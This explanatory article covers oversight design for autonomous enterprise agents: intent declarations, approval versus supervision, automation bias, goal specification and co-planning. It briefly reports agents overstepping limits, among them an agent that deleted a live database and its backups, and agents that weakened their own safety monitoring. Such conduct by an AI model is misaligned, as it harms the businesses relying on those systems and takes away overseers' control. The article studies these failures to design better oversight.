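# Human-in-the-loop interaction design for autonomous enterprise agents: stating intent, interrupting and handing off

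## What is a human in the loop of an autonomous agent?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that plans and takes actions through tools to reach a goal. The tools may send email, run code or change records. An enterprise agent does this inside a company, with access to its accounts, customer files or source code. A human in the loop is a person who can direct, approve, correct or stop the agent's work before its effects are final. Interaction design for such agents deals with the screens, messages and controls people use to state the outcome they want, review a plan, halt a run and take a case back. Engineers who automated chemical plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles in the 1970s and 1980s faced much of the same problem, and designers still use their vocabulary.

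### How an agent differs from a chatbot and a script

A chatbot receives a message and returns text. If someone pastes in a supplier's invoice and asks whether the total matches the order, the reply may be wrong, but it doesn't affect the company's money until a person acts on it. That person has a chance to catch the error first, although nobody designed this step as a check.

Scripted workflow automation takes actions, but it follows steps that a programmer set in advance. A typical invoice script reads the order number, compares two totals, posts the invoice if they agree and queues everything else for a clerk. People can inspect the script once before it goes live and know every branch it can take.

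An agent works in a cycle. The language model receives the goal, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far, and produces the next action. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, runs that action and adds the result to the record. The cycle repeats with the longer record until the model reports that the goal has been reached or the agent hits a limit. When two totals differ, an agent may look for a second delivery, find a credit note in an old email and write to the supplier. Nobody chose those steps beforehand, and the agent may take different ones for the next invoice. So inspecting the system once before launch is no longer enough to check what it will do, and the chatbot's accidental safeguard is also gone.

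*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents are difficult to oversee because they produce streams of tiny actions with no clear decision points. Each action may matter little, but together they may do serious harm, and reviewing all of them would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

A person can step into the cycle after the model chooses an action and before the harness executes it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common ways to arrange this. The harness can pause before every consequential action and ask for confirmation. It can let the agent act and show the result to a person before committing it. Or it can let the agent run and halt only on a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. Since these gates are harness settings, a company can choose them separately for each tool and task.

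### A working day in accounts payable

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent for accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. The agent matches invoices to purchase orders and delivery records, writes to suppliers about discrepancies, and schedules payments. One employee, the payables supervisor, is responsible for its work. The company and its figures are invented, but similar products exist. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes an agent that monitors mailboxes for invoices, analyses them and shows drafts to "agent supervisors" for review. The agent in the example goes further by also scheduling payments.

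At 8:30 the supervisor tells the agent that by evening each of the 140 invoices that have come in should have either a payment date or a recorded reason for waiting. The agent may write to known suppliers about missing paperwork. It must ask before scheduling any payment above €10,000, and it may never change a supplier's bank details. These instructions are an intent declaration, which contains the outcome, the success criteria by which both sides will judge it, the constraints and the authority limits. Corrections are easiest at this stage because the agent has not acted yet, but the supervisor also knows least about what will come up during the day.

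Ten minutes later the agent returns a plan to sort by due date, match, and then write to every supplier whose delivery came up short. The supervisor removes one supplier that the purchasing department is already negotiating with, then lets the agent start. Agreeing on an editable plan like this is called co-planning.

The first approval prompts arrive at nine. For each one, the supervisor must allow or refuse a single action, such as a payment of €14,200 to a steel supplier, with the invoice, order and delivery note attached. By eleven the supervisor has answered eighteen prompts, all for harmless actions, and reads the attachments less closely than at nine, a decline in care known as approval fatigue.

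Between prompts, the supervisor can watch the agent through the trace, the harness's record of the agent's steps, reasons and results. Microsoft gives users a timeline like this for each task, showing the steps of the agent and people side by side. The agent also acts under its own user identity, so an auditor can tell its actions from an employee's. In the example, the trace at 11:30 shows letters to four suppliers complaining of short deliveries. The supervisor happens to know that the warehouse booked yesterday's goods late, so the shortages are not real. This is a silent error: no check failed and no warning appeared, so only a person who looks for it will find it.

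The supervisor interrupts the agent by pressing pause and tells it to disregard yesterday's delivery records until the warehouse has corrected them. She then restarts it from a checkpoint, a saved state of the work from before the first letter. The checkpoint restores the agent's own records but does not recall the letters already sent to four suppliers, so somebody has to write to them and apologise. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts rollback among the traditional oversight tools that may fail with agents, because some actions cannot be undone.

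At 1:15 the agent stops to ask which order an invoice refers to, because the order number on it belongs to two orders from different years. A person answers in ten seconds. Microsoft's agent also stops when it cannot identify a vendor or classify an invoice line, and it needs a person's approval before it creates a new vendor record.

At 2:40 an email in a supplier's name gives a new bank account and urges payment today. The agent can't make the change under its authority limits, and the message may be a fraud. It passes responsibility for the invoice to the supervisor (a handoff), along with the email, the account history and a note of what it has done so far. The supervisor has no authority over bank details either, so she sends the case to the treasury department (an escalation). Treasury calls the supplier on a known number and updates the record. The supervisor then returns the invoice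 to the agent (a handback), which schedules it for payment. At five the supervisor reviews the 121 invoices that have payment dates and the 19 still waiting, each with a reason.

A person can be "in the loop" in different senses. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that each position shows the person different information and requires a different amount of time and effort. The supervisor approving the steel payment saw three documents but none of the letters, while the supervisor reading the trace saw the letters only after they had been sent. The paper adds that if an opaque agent asks about an irreversible act after committing it, the agent is only notifying the person, who can no longer control the act.

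The demand on the person also varies over the day. *Designing AI agents that know when to step back*, an article on user-experience design, plots the user's involvement as a curve that starts high while the user sets goals, drops during the run and spikes at the final review. In the example, the four mistaken letters went out during the run, when involvement was low.

### Levels of automation and mixed initiative

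Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed levels of automation, a scale for describing such arrangements, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people work with remotely operated underwater vehicles. They were interested in supervisory control, in which a computer runs a device by itself for short periods while a person monitors it and occasionally steps in or gives it new instructions. People at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not, as the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recounts.

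There are ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does all the deciding. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects one, which the person may or may not use. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6 it announces its choice early enough for the person to stop it. At level 7 it acts and must report afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if someone asks, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides to. At level 10 the computer decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

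For agents, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. An approval prompt is level 5, and a payment that will go out at four o'clock unless somebody cancels it is level 6. The two screens may look nearly the same, but if the supervisor is at lunch and doesn't respond, the level 5 action waits while the level 6 action goes ahead.

Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, but according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the original report was never meant to provide any. A single level also fits an agent poorly, so it makes more sense to assign a level to each action. The payables agent looks up orders at level 8, since its lookups are recorded in the trace for anyone who asks, and pays large invoices at level 5. It has no access to bank details.

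The levels describe how far the computer goes, but not who starts an exchange. Researchers use the term mixed initiative for interaction that either side can start. Marti Hearst's introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, defines it as a flexible strategy in which human and computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time. The supervisor's pause at 11:30 and the agent's question at 1:15 are both examples, the first started by the human and the second by the agent. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* gives a rule for when a system should act, ask or do nothing. It also calls for quick ways for users to start and end an automated service, because a system that is unsure of a user's goals will sometimes choose badly.

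### Why monitoring is hard

All of this assumes that the person who is free to step in will notice when they need to. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation*, which is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support. The operators must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

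The first problem with monitoring is attention. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The second problem is knowledge. The plant has a computer because it makes decisions faster and weighs more factors than the operator can. Bainbridge called monitoring those decisions "an impossible task", because the operator cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

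Taking over is difficult even for an operator whose skills have not faded. An operator running a process by hand has a mental picture of its current state, which takes time to form. Operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to form it. An operator who steps in only after an alarm must act without that picture, when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

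Bainbridge's argument about taking over applies only partly to invoices. She noted that a system can just shut down if doing so is simple and cheap, and that the hard cases are those like an aircraft in flight. An invoice can usually wait an hour, so the supervisor has time to read up on the bank-details case. Her argument about monitoring applies almost in full, since a long list of mostly correct matches is a display on which very little happens. She also warned that automatic control can camouflage a fault by compensating for it until the trend is out of control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but an agent that finds a plausible way around a missing delivery record hides the problem.

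Monitoring can fail through what psychologists later called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define it as the use of automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant searching and checking. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and to commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation. A supervisor who skips an invoice because the agent raised no question risks an omission error. Approving a payment on the agent's recommendation when the attached delivery note contradicts it is a commission error.

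An experiment reported by Skitka in *Automation*, a study for NASA, measured both. Eighty students worked through simulated flights, keeping a marker on a target while responding to gauges and map positions. Some had an automated aid that told them when and how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no instruction for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without an instruction, while students who had no aid missed 0.18 of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on their screen.

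Yet the students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, though the errors it caused were of a kind that unaided students hardly made. Those with the aid made these errors even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. The participants were undergraduates with a few minutes of practice, so the exact rates should not be applied to accountants. The bias also appears among professionals using current AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians with a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

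### Approving each action or supervising the run

In per-action approval, the agent waits for a person to approve each action. In supervision, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the common terms "in-the-loop" for approval checkpoints and "on-the-loop" for monitoring. It argues that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex sequences, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

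Choosing between the two arrangements means trading the supervisor's attention against the number of errors caught. Suppose, as an invented example, that the payables agent takes 900 actions in a day and nine are wrong. If the supervisor spends 20 seconds approving each action, the work takes five hours and catches all nine mistakes if the supervisor is perfectly careful. If only the large payments and the letters to suppliers need approval, the supervisor might review 40 actions that include six of the mistakes. At a minute each, the supervisor catches those six in 40 minutes, but can catch the other three only by watching the agent. In this example, approving every action catches more mistakes, but approval takes more than seven times as long.

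But a supervisor becomes less careful over 900 prompts. If fatigue halves the supervisor's catch rate, five hours of approving finds four or five mistakes, fewer than the 40 attentive minutes did. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also argues that too much oversight reduces the time saved by delegation, and that the quality of review can fall when requests come too often or under time pressure. The point at which more approvals start to catch fewer mistakes depends on how fast care declines and on how well the company can tell in advance which actions are risky. If the mistaken letters had looked like routine correspondence, nobody would have put them among the 40.

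Programmers, who have used agents heavily, have been moving from approval towards supervision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that repeatedly clicking through these prompts leads people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the prompts on most of its subscription plans with a classifier, a program that checks each action (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Enterprise customers still had to opt in then.

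Users had begun to give the agent more autonomy before the default changed. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, as reported in gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval about 20% of the time, while experienced users did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This is consistent with users moving from approving actions to supervising the agent, but part of the rise may occur because users who no longer get prompts can only object by interrupting. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* links the interruptions to complex tasks, which experienced users may attempt more often. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many errors users missed.

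Most people mix the two. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that they set limits in advance, monitored the run and reviewed results afterwards, and that the balance changed with risk, trust and time pressure. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a tool that loosens its limits because the user has clicked "allow" two hundred times may be learning from the user's inattention.

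Supervision requires more of the interface than approval does, because no prompt brings each action to the person. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who runs seven agents in seven terminal windows and cannot easily see where each one is or how a decision in one affects another. Adomaitis wants something closer to a control room, in which a person can "enter at the right level, at the right time". The Singapore Consensus would let companies relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Bainbridge's argument is a fairly strong objection to that policy, because each relaxation leaves the supervisor with fewer errors to see and less practice in spotting them.

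## How can a user state the outcome an agent should reach?

When a supervisor stops approving every action, the instructions she gives at the start matter more. Because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, those instructions have to describe the result she wants.

### Describing a result instead of steps

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to the company's coding agent, distinguishes a goal from an ordinary prompt by when the work ends. Codex carries out an ordinary prompt, reports and waits. When given a goal, it compares the result with the stated outcome and keeps working if it hasn't reached that outcome yet.

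In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits similarly report that they got the most out of goal prompts when they wrote specific success criteria and left out instructions. In one task, the agent turned each software project's publicly recorded flaws into search rules for finding similar code. Each rule had to flag the vulnerable version of the code but not the repaired one, which anyone can check without knowing how the agent wrote the rule.

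Many users of coding agents already leave most of the steps to the agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

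A list of steps has the advantage of limiting the work to what is on the list. For example, a script that only posts invoices will never write to a supplier. When the user states only an outcome, the agent may try anything that seems to lead to it, so the user has to write the limits separately.

### The parts of a declaration

Suppose the payables supervisor types "clear this month's invoices". "Clear" could mean paying the invoices, matching them to orders or just emptying the queue. "This month's" could mean dated, received or due in November. The table shows her request rewritten as a full intent declaration.

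| Part | What the supervisor writes | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Every supplier invoice received from 1 to 30 November has a payment date or a recorded reason for waiting. | The agent matches every invoice to an order and schedules no payments. |
| Success criteria | The two groups add up to the number received. Every invoice with a payment date matches an order and a delivery record. | The agent reports that it has finished, and the supervisor has to recheck everything. |
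| Constraints | Pay nothing before its due date. Leave out suppliers on the purchasing department's dispute list. | The agent pays a supplier in the middle of a dispute. |
| Authority limits | The agent may write to known suppliers about missing paperwork. It must ask before scheduling any payment above €10,000. It may never change bank details. | The agent changes a bank account because an email asked for it. |
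| Deadline and budget | Finish by 5 p.m. on 2 December and spend at most €50 on computing. | The agent spends €200 on computing to settle a €30 invoice. |
| Conditions for stopping | Stop if the ledger is down or ten invoices in a row fail the same check. Report what you tried and what you need. | The agent complains to forty suppliers about shortages that come from a delay in the warehouse's records. |

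Constraints and authority limits are easy to confuse. A constraint applies to whoever does the work, so the supervisor shouldn't pay a disputed invoice either. An authority limit applies only to the agent, so the supervisor can schedule a €14,200 payment herself.

Success criteria determine when the agent may stop. OpenAI contrasts the goal "Improve performance" with one that requires response times below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while all correctness tests still pass. An agent that cuts the time from 180 to 135 milliseconds could reasonably stop under the first goal but would have to continue under the second. OpenAI also warns against goals that are too narrow. An agent told to fix one failing test may look in the wrong place if the fault is in another component.

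Stopping conditions matter most when the full outcome may be unachievable. In OpenAI's main example, Codex had to reproduce the results of a finance paper, but an exact replay was impossible because the original random seeds and training data were unavailable. The stated goal was therefore to produce the strongest reproduction the available materials allowed and a report that separated approximate results from blocked ones. Without that wording, the agent might have presented a close match as an exact one.

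Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested how agents handle incomplete instructions. They wrote a complete version of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a sales report, and then versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models ran in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers scored separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the constraints, and counted a run as a success only if it did both.

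| What the instructions lacked | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

If the user leaves out the goal, the agent usually fails to finish, which the user will notice. An agent given no constraints finishes as often as one with complete instructions, so the user can miss a violation because the result looks fine. Runs with vague constraints succeeded 33.7% of the time, more often than runs with none.

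The zero came from a test in which the researchers scored agents against rules the agents had never received, and provided tools that reached protected information or broke the rules. It therefore shows what happens when an unstated rule matters and agents are able to break it, but not how often that occurs at work. The figure for missing goals is probably too low for real use, because agents that stopped to ask a question got no reply. Still, the results support Huang and colleagues' advice to state permitted actions and data access first.

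They also found that performance on complete instructions poorly predicted performance on incomplete ones. Of the five models, the two GPT models had the highest success rates with complete instructions and the lowest across the incomplete versions. A company that tests agents only on carefully written tasks could therefore choose one that does poorly when users leave out details.

### Two readings of the same declaration

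Even the full declaration in the table leaves the meaning of "payment" open. Suppose a supplier sends three invoices of €4,000 each, due on the same day, and the company's bank combines them into one transfer. If "payment" means the amount on an invoice, each one is below €10,000 and the agent can schedule all three without asking. If it means a bank transfer, the total is €12,000 and the agent has to ask first.

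The supervisor could define "payment", but another word will be unclear later. It may help more to explain that the limit exists because the treasury department wants to see every transfer above €10,000. The agent can then resolve this case and some that the supervisor hasn't thought of, such as a payment split in two.

### The forms an interface can offer

Free text is the quickest way to write a declaration, and the user can put anything in it. But an empty chat box doesn't show what is missing. A structured form does, because a blank field, such as one for authority limits, is easy to see. *The Human-Agent Experience*, a collection of design patterns for agents, illustrates a form with checkboxes for what the agent may change, such as an item's title, and what it must leave alone. However, a form only covers what its designer thought of, and few designers would include a field for purchasing's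 dispute list.

An interface can use conversation and structured screens in turn. Adobe's *Designing trust for agentic AI in enterprise software* describes user research in which people liked conversation for exploring a problem but expected structured screens they could inspect when committing to a decision. Adobe gives no participant numbers, so this is more a hint for designers than a measured result. OpenAI recommends a similar order for Codex, in which the user describes the work in plain language, Codex drafts a goal, and the user tightens the criteria, constraints and stopping condition before activating the goal.

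A standing instruction file holds rules that apply to every task, so nobody has to repeat them. Programmers often keep one, called AGENTS.md, next to their code. The payables department could use such a file for its ban on changing bank details. But a rule can stay in the file after it is no longer needed, or apply to tasks nobody meant it to cover. A written specification covers a single piece of work in more detail. It suits projects on which several departments must agree before the agent starts, but it takes too long to write for everyday requests.

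All of these forms produce text that a model has to interpret, whereas the harness or the connected system enforces permission scopes. If the agent's ledger account cannot edit bank details, the agent cannot change them there even if it misreads its instructions. However, scopes are coarse. A ledger can block a type of action, but it usually has no record of which suppliers are in a dispute.

*The Human-Agent Experience* also shows an authority slider with three positions. The agent only observes and reports at the first, suggests actions and waits for approval at the second, and acts on its own within set boundaries at the third. One setting for the whole agent is too coarse, as with Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation, so the supervisor would need a separate slider for each type of action.

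### Goals with a checkable result in two products

Codex and Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for companies to build and run their own agents, let users state an outcome and how to test whether the agent has reached it.

In Codex, the user types "/goal" followed by the outcome. The goal applies only to that conversation. After each turn, the harness lets the agent continue if the goal is still active, budget remains and no user message is waiting. Before marking the goal complete, the agent must check the outcome against concrete evidence such as test results or changed files. Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal. If the budget runs out before the goal is met, the agent should stop and summarise its progress, and OpenAI does not count this as completion.

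In Claude Managed Agents, the user writes a rubric, a document that lists the criteria and how to score each one. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains that the harness then sets up a separate grader, which reports which criteria passed and failed so that the agent can revise its work. The grader has its own context window, so it doesn't see the main agent's working and isn't influenced by the agent's choices. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) demonstrate this in *Outcomes* with an agent that writes research briefs. Their grader opens every web link and checks every quotation, because agents are good at producing work that only looks finished.

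Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that its customer Wisedocs grades document reviews against internal guidelines and now completes them 50% faster. That figure comes from the vendor and doesn't measure whether the reviews catch more errors.

A separate grader seems safer than an agent that audits its own work, because the agent may repeat its mistakes in the audit. But neither can check for requirements the user left out. If the rubric doesn't mention the dispute list, the grader will approve a payment to a disputed supplier, and the supervisor will see that every check passed.

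### What users leave out, and what it costs

Most users leave a lot out of their first request. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) analysed the first messages of 718 real sessions with coding agents. In 88% of them, the user only named the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with a few extra details such as a link. Only 5% included the information that proved most valuable, which was the behaviour the user wanted in place of a bug or the reason for wanting a new feature. These figures don't cover details that users may have added in later messages.

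To measure the effect of sparse requests, Kim and colleagues rewrote each of 381 programming tasks from existing benchmarks with different amounts of information, keeping the correct solution and the tests the same. When the requests were as sparse as real ones, the share of tasks that seven models solved fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features.

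The researchers then removed one type of information at a time, using four of the models. Leaving out the desired behaviour lowered the success rate on bug fixes by 8 points. Leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's system and all remaining extras lowered it by only 1.8 points in total. A casual tone made no significant difference. Leaving out the reason for a new feature lowered the success rate by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was statistically significant for only one model. This modestly supports telling an agent why a limit exists.

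A longer request isn't necessarily better. A supervisor who writes three paragraphs about a stuck invoice but never says what should happen to it has left out the most useful sentence. This study did not include the strongest available models, which may be better at guessing the intended outcome.

The consequences are worse when the user doesn't make clear which object to act on. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 types of maintenance task for software systems, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The agents ran without approval prompts.

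When an agent acted on an instruction that named its target exactly, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. When the description fitted several objects, as "the old one" might, the rate fell to 8.6%, and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75.1% of runs. Vagueness about the action lowered the rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Telling the agent that the system was shared had almost no effect on whether it acted or how well. So the payables supervisor protects herself better by giving the agent a supplier's account number than by warning it to be careful.

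Ji and colleagues link their results to a reported 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent was working on a task meant for a test system, but the instruction did not enforce that limit. The agent deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on them.

Agents also fail for reasons other than unstated requirements. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play 44 users, who asked for the same 74 web tasks in their own words. Across nine agents, the average share of requirements met fell from 68.9% with the original wording to 44.1% with the users' wording. The researchers looked for the main cause in each of the 1,230 runs that scored worse than the original request. Only 17.1% lost points solely because the user had never mentioned a requirement. In 59.9%, the agent responded to what the user said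 but still got something wrong. In another 11.2%, the agent stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a review, which the scoring treated as failure.

Some of that 59.9% may still come from loose wording, since the simulated users could mention a requirement without stating it precisely. Real people may also leave out more than the simulated users did, or different things. But the result is a good reason not to blame every failure on the person who wrote the request.

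An omission also seems to do less harm when the agent can find the missing information elsewhere. Program code contains many clues about what a function should do, which may be why the losses in Kim and colleagues' study were moderate. An agent would find little in a ledger about which suppliers are in a dispute or how much it may pay without asking. The supervisor should therefore focus on stating the facts that only she knows or that are recorded only in another department's files.

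### Who directs agents well

Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions suggests that the person who knows the work should write the declaration, even if they cannot program. Anthropic used a model to rate each user's expertise in the task at hand, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the reverse. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the month-end case it handles wrongly.

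A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the record contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so users with a working knowledge of the field succeeded nearly as often as those who had mastered it.

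The user's occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The difference between novices and experts was also larger when something went wrong. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of those sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups.

These figures don't isolate the effect of a well-written instruction. Precise directions were one of the signals used to rate expertise, and the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcript. A user whose session is going badly may also look less expert, because the agent has more to correct. Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the results afterwards. Even so, the pattern is a reason to let payables staff direct the payables agent, with help from IT on permissions.

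### Wording authority limits

In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Users should therefore state the task separately from the agent's permissions, and tell the agent that task instructions never expand those permissions.

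Suppose the supervisor writes "don't send any messages while you sort the mailbox", meaning messages to suppliers. An agent could follow this rule all day and also withhold alerts that should reach her. It is safer to name the recipients and say when the rule ends. The declaration should also list controls that the agent must leave alone whatever else it is asked to do, such as alerts, logs and approval settings. Because the agent could misread the declaration, she should also ask the IT department for a permission scope covering those controls.

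The user also has to decide how the agent should treat actions her list doesn't mention. Agents in Huang and colleagues' tests usually broke rules that nobody had stated, so it would be unwise to rely on them to infer a ban. She could require permission for every unlisted action, but then each harmless action she forgot to list would trigger an approval prompt, and too many prompts make people careless. A reasonable compromise is to require permission by default only for actions that spend money, contact outsiders or change records.

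### Can a declaration be complete before work starts?

One objection is that people often discover what they want only when they see a result. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a simulated user asked for a simple dinner from a store's two-for-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. The suggestion met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it two out of five and complained about the list of options. Few people would think to specify in advance that they want only one dinner suggestion.

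*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of conversations between programmers and coding agents, sorted sessions by user behavior. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. People who changed their goal midway were much rarer, at 4.6% of the sessions in which users left the coding to the agent. This suggests that most people can state the outcome in advance but find it harder to specify the details of a good result. However, the classification doesn't show whether users who correct a draft had their standard in mind all along or formed it on seeing the draft.

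Products already let users discover some of what they want as they go. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises users who can't define a goal to begin with a plan or to have Codex interview them and draft one, and users can adjust constraints after work has started. If a task recurs, the user can also improve the declaration between runs. For example, a supervisor who finds in November that she wants the waiting invoices grouped by supplier can add that to December's criteria.

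The objection is much weaker for authority limits. The supervisor can learn from a badly grouped list because it wastes only a few minutes of her time. But if she learns from the result that the agent should not have been able to change bank details, the money may already be gone. She also doesn't need to see a result to know that limit, because the company had the same rule for its clerks.

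## Does it help to review the agent's plan before work starts?

Even when a user states their intent carefully, the agent still chooses the steps. Co-planning lets the user change those steps before work starts, as the payables supervisor did when she removed a supplier from the plan. However, a person can approve a bad plan as easily as a bad payment, and reviewing the plan takes time.

### How co-planning works in Magentic-UI

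*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's open-source research prototype of the same name, which browses the web, runs code and works with files. A lead agent called the Orchestrator interacts with the user and directs other agents, such as WebSurfer, which operates a browser, and Coder, which writes and runs programs. The software also lists the user as a team member, so the Orchestrator can assign them a step.

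If a request isn't clear enough, the Orchestrator asks the user a question. It then drafts a plan, sometimes after searching the web or looking up a plan from an earlier task. Each step has an assigned actor, a title and details. For example, suppose the user wants a file listing the latest research papers on agents that operate computers. In step 1, WebSurfer searches an online archive and gathers information about the papers. In step 2, Coder puts their titles, authors, dates, abstracts and links into a file.

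The user can edit the steps on screen, ask for changes in the chat or have the Orchestrator write a new plan. The Orchestrator shows an updated plan after each round and starts work only when the user accepts one.

At every turn during the run, the Orchestrator notes whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs to change, and which agent should do what next. If the plan needs to change, for example because a website no longer works, the Orchestrator drafts a new one and asks the user to approve it. Even after the user accepts a plan, a separate "action guard" asks about individual risky actions.

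### Why the plan is in plain language

Mozannar and colleagues made the plan a list of sentences because users find it easier to read and edit than a Python program. They accepted several drawbacks by not using Python, which can express almost any procedure.

The list has no branches or parallel steps. A condition such as "Write to the supplier unless a credit note explains the difference" would have to go into the details of a single step, where the agent has to interpret it. The steps are also loosely worded. One step can cover many actions, and the researchers often saw an agent do more in a step than its description entailed. A user who accepts the plan therefore agrees to a general direction without knowing exactly which actions the agent will take. On three of the four benchmarks the researchers used, the median plan had only two steps, which is quick to read but leaves out a lot. Longer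 plans would include more detail but take more effort to check.

### What a knowledgeable user adds

Mozannar and colleagues expected that co-planning could expose a misunderstanding before the agent works for an hour on the wrong task, and that it would let users add what they know. For example, someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop may know that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one, while the agent would reasonably plan to search Amazon. They also expected that some users may plan better than the agent, and that a user who has seen the plan may not need to watch the run so closely.

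The researchers tested the value of such help on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require browsing, reading files or running code. GPT-4o powered the agents, and a language model also played the user. One simulated user was GPT-4o with side information about each task, including a plan written by a person. The other was o4-mini, a stronger model, with no side information.

| Who helped the agents | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
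| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 30.3% | – |
| A stronger model without side information | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| The same model with side information | 51.9% | 10% |

The simulated user helped more when it had information about the task than when it was a better model. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from reviewing plans, because the simulated user also answered calls for help and supplied the final answer whenever the agents failed to give one. The user with side information supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, which could account for much of the 21.6-point gain. It also had a written solution to consult, which few real users have.

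Microsoft ran these tests in April and May 2025. By July, the best entry on GAIA's public leaderboard had reached 80%, and models are far stronger now, so the 30.3% is a poor guide to how often a current agent would fail. The comparison between the two simulated users is more likely to still hold, because even a better model lacks facts that aren't recorded anywhere it can look.

### Twelve users try it

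The researchers also observed 12 first-time users of Magentic-UI for about an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna appetizer recipes in an alphabetical file, and working out whether a family would save money with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

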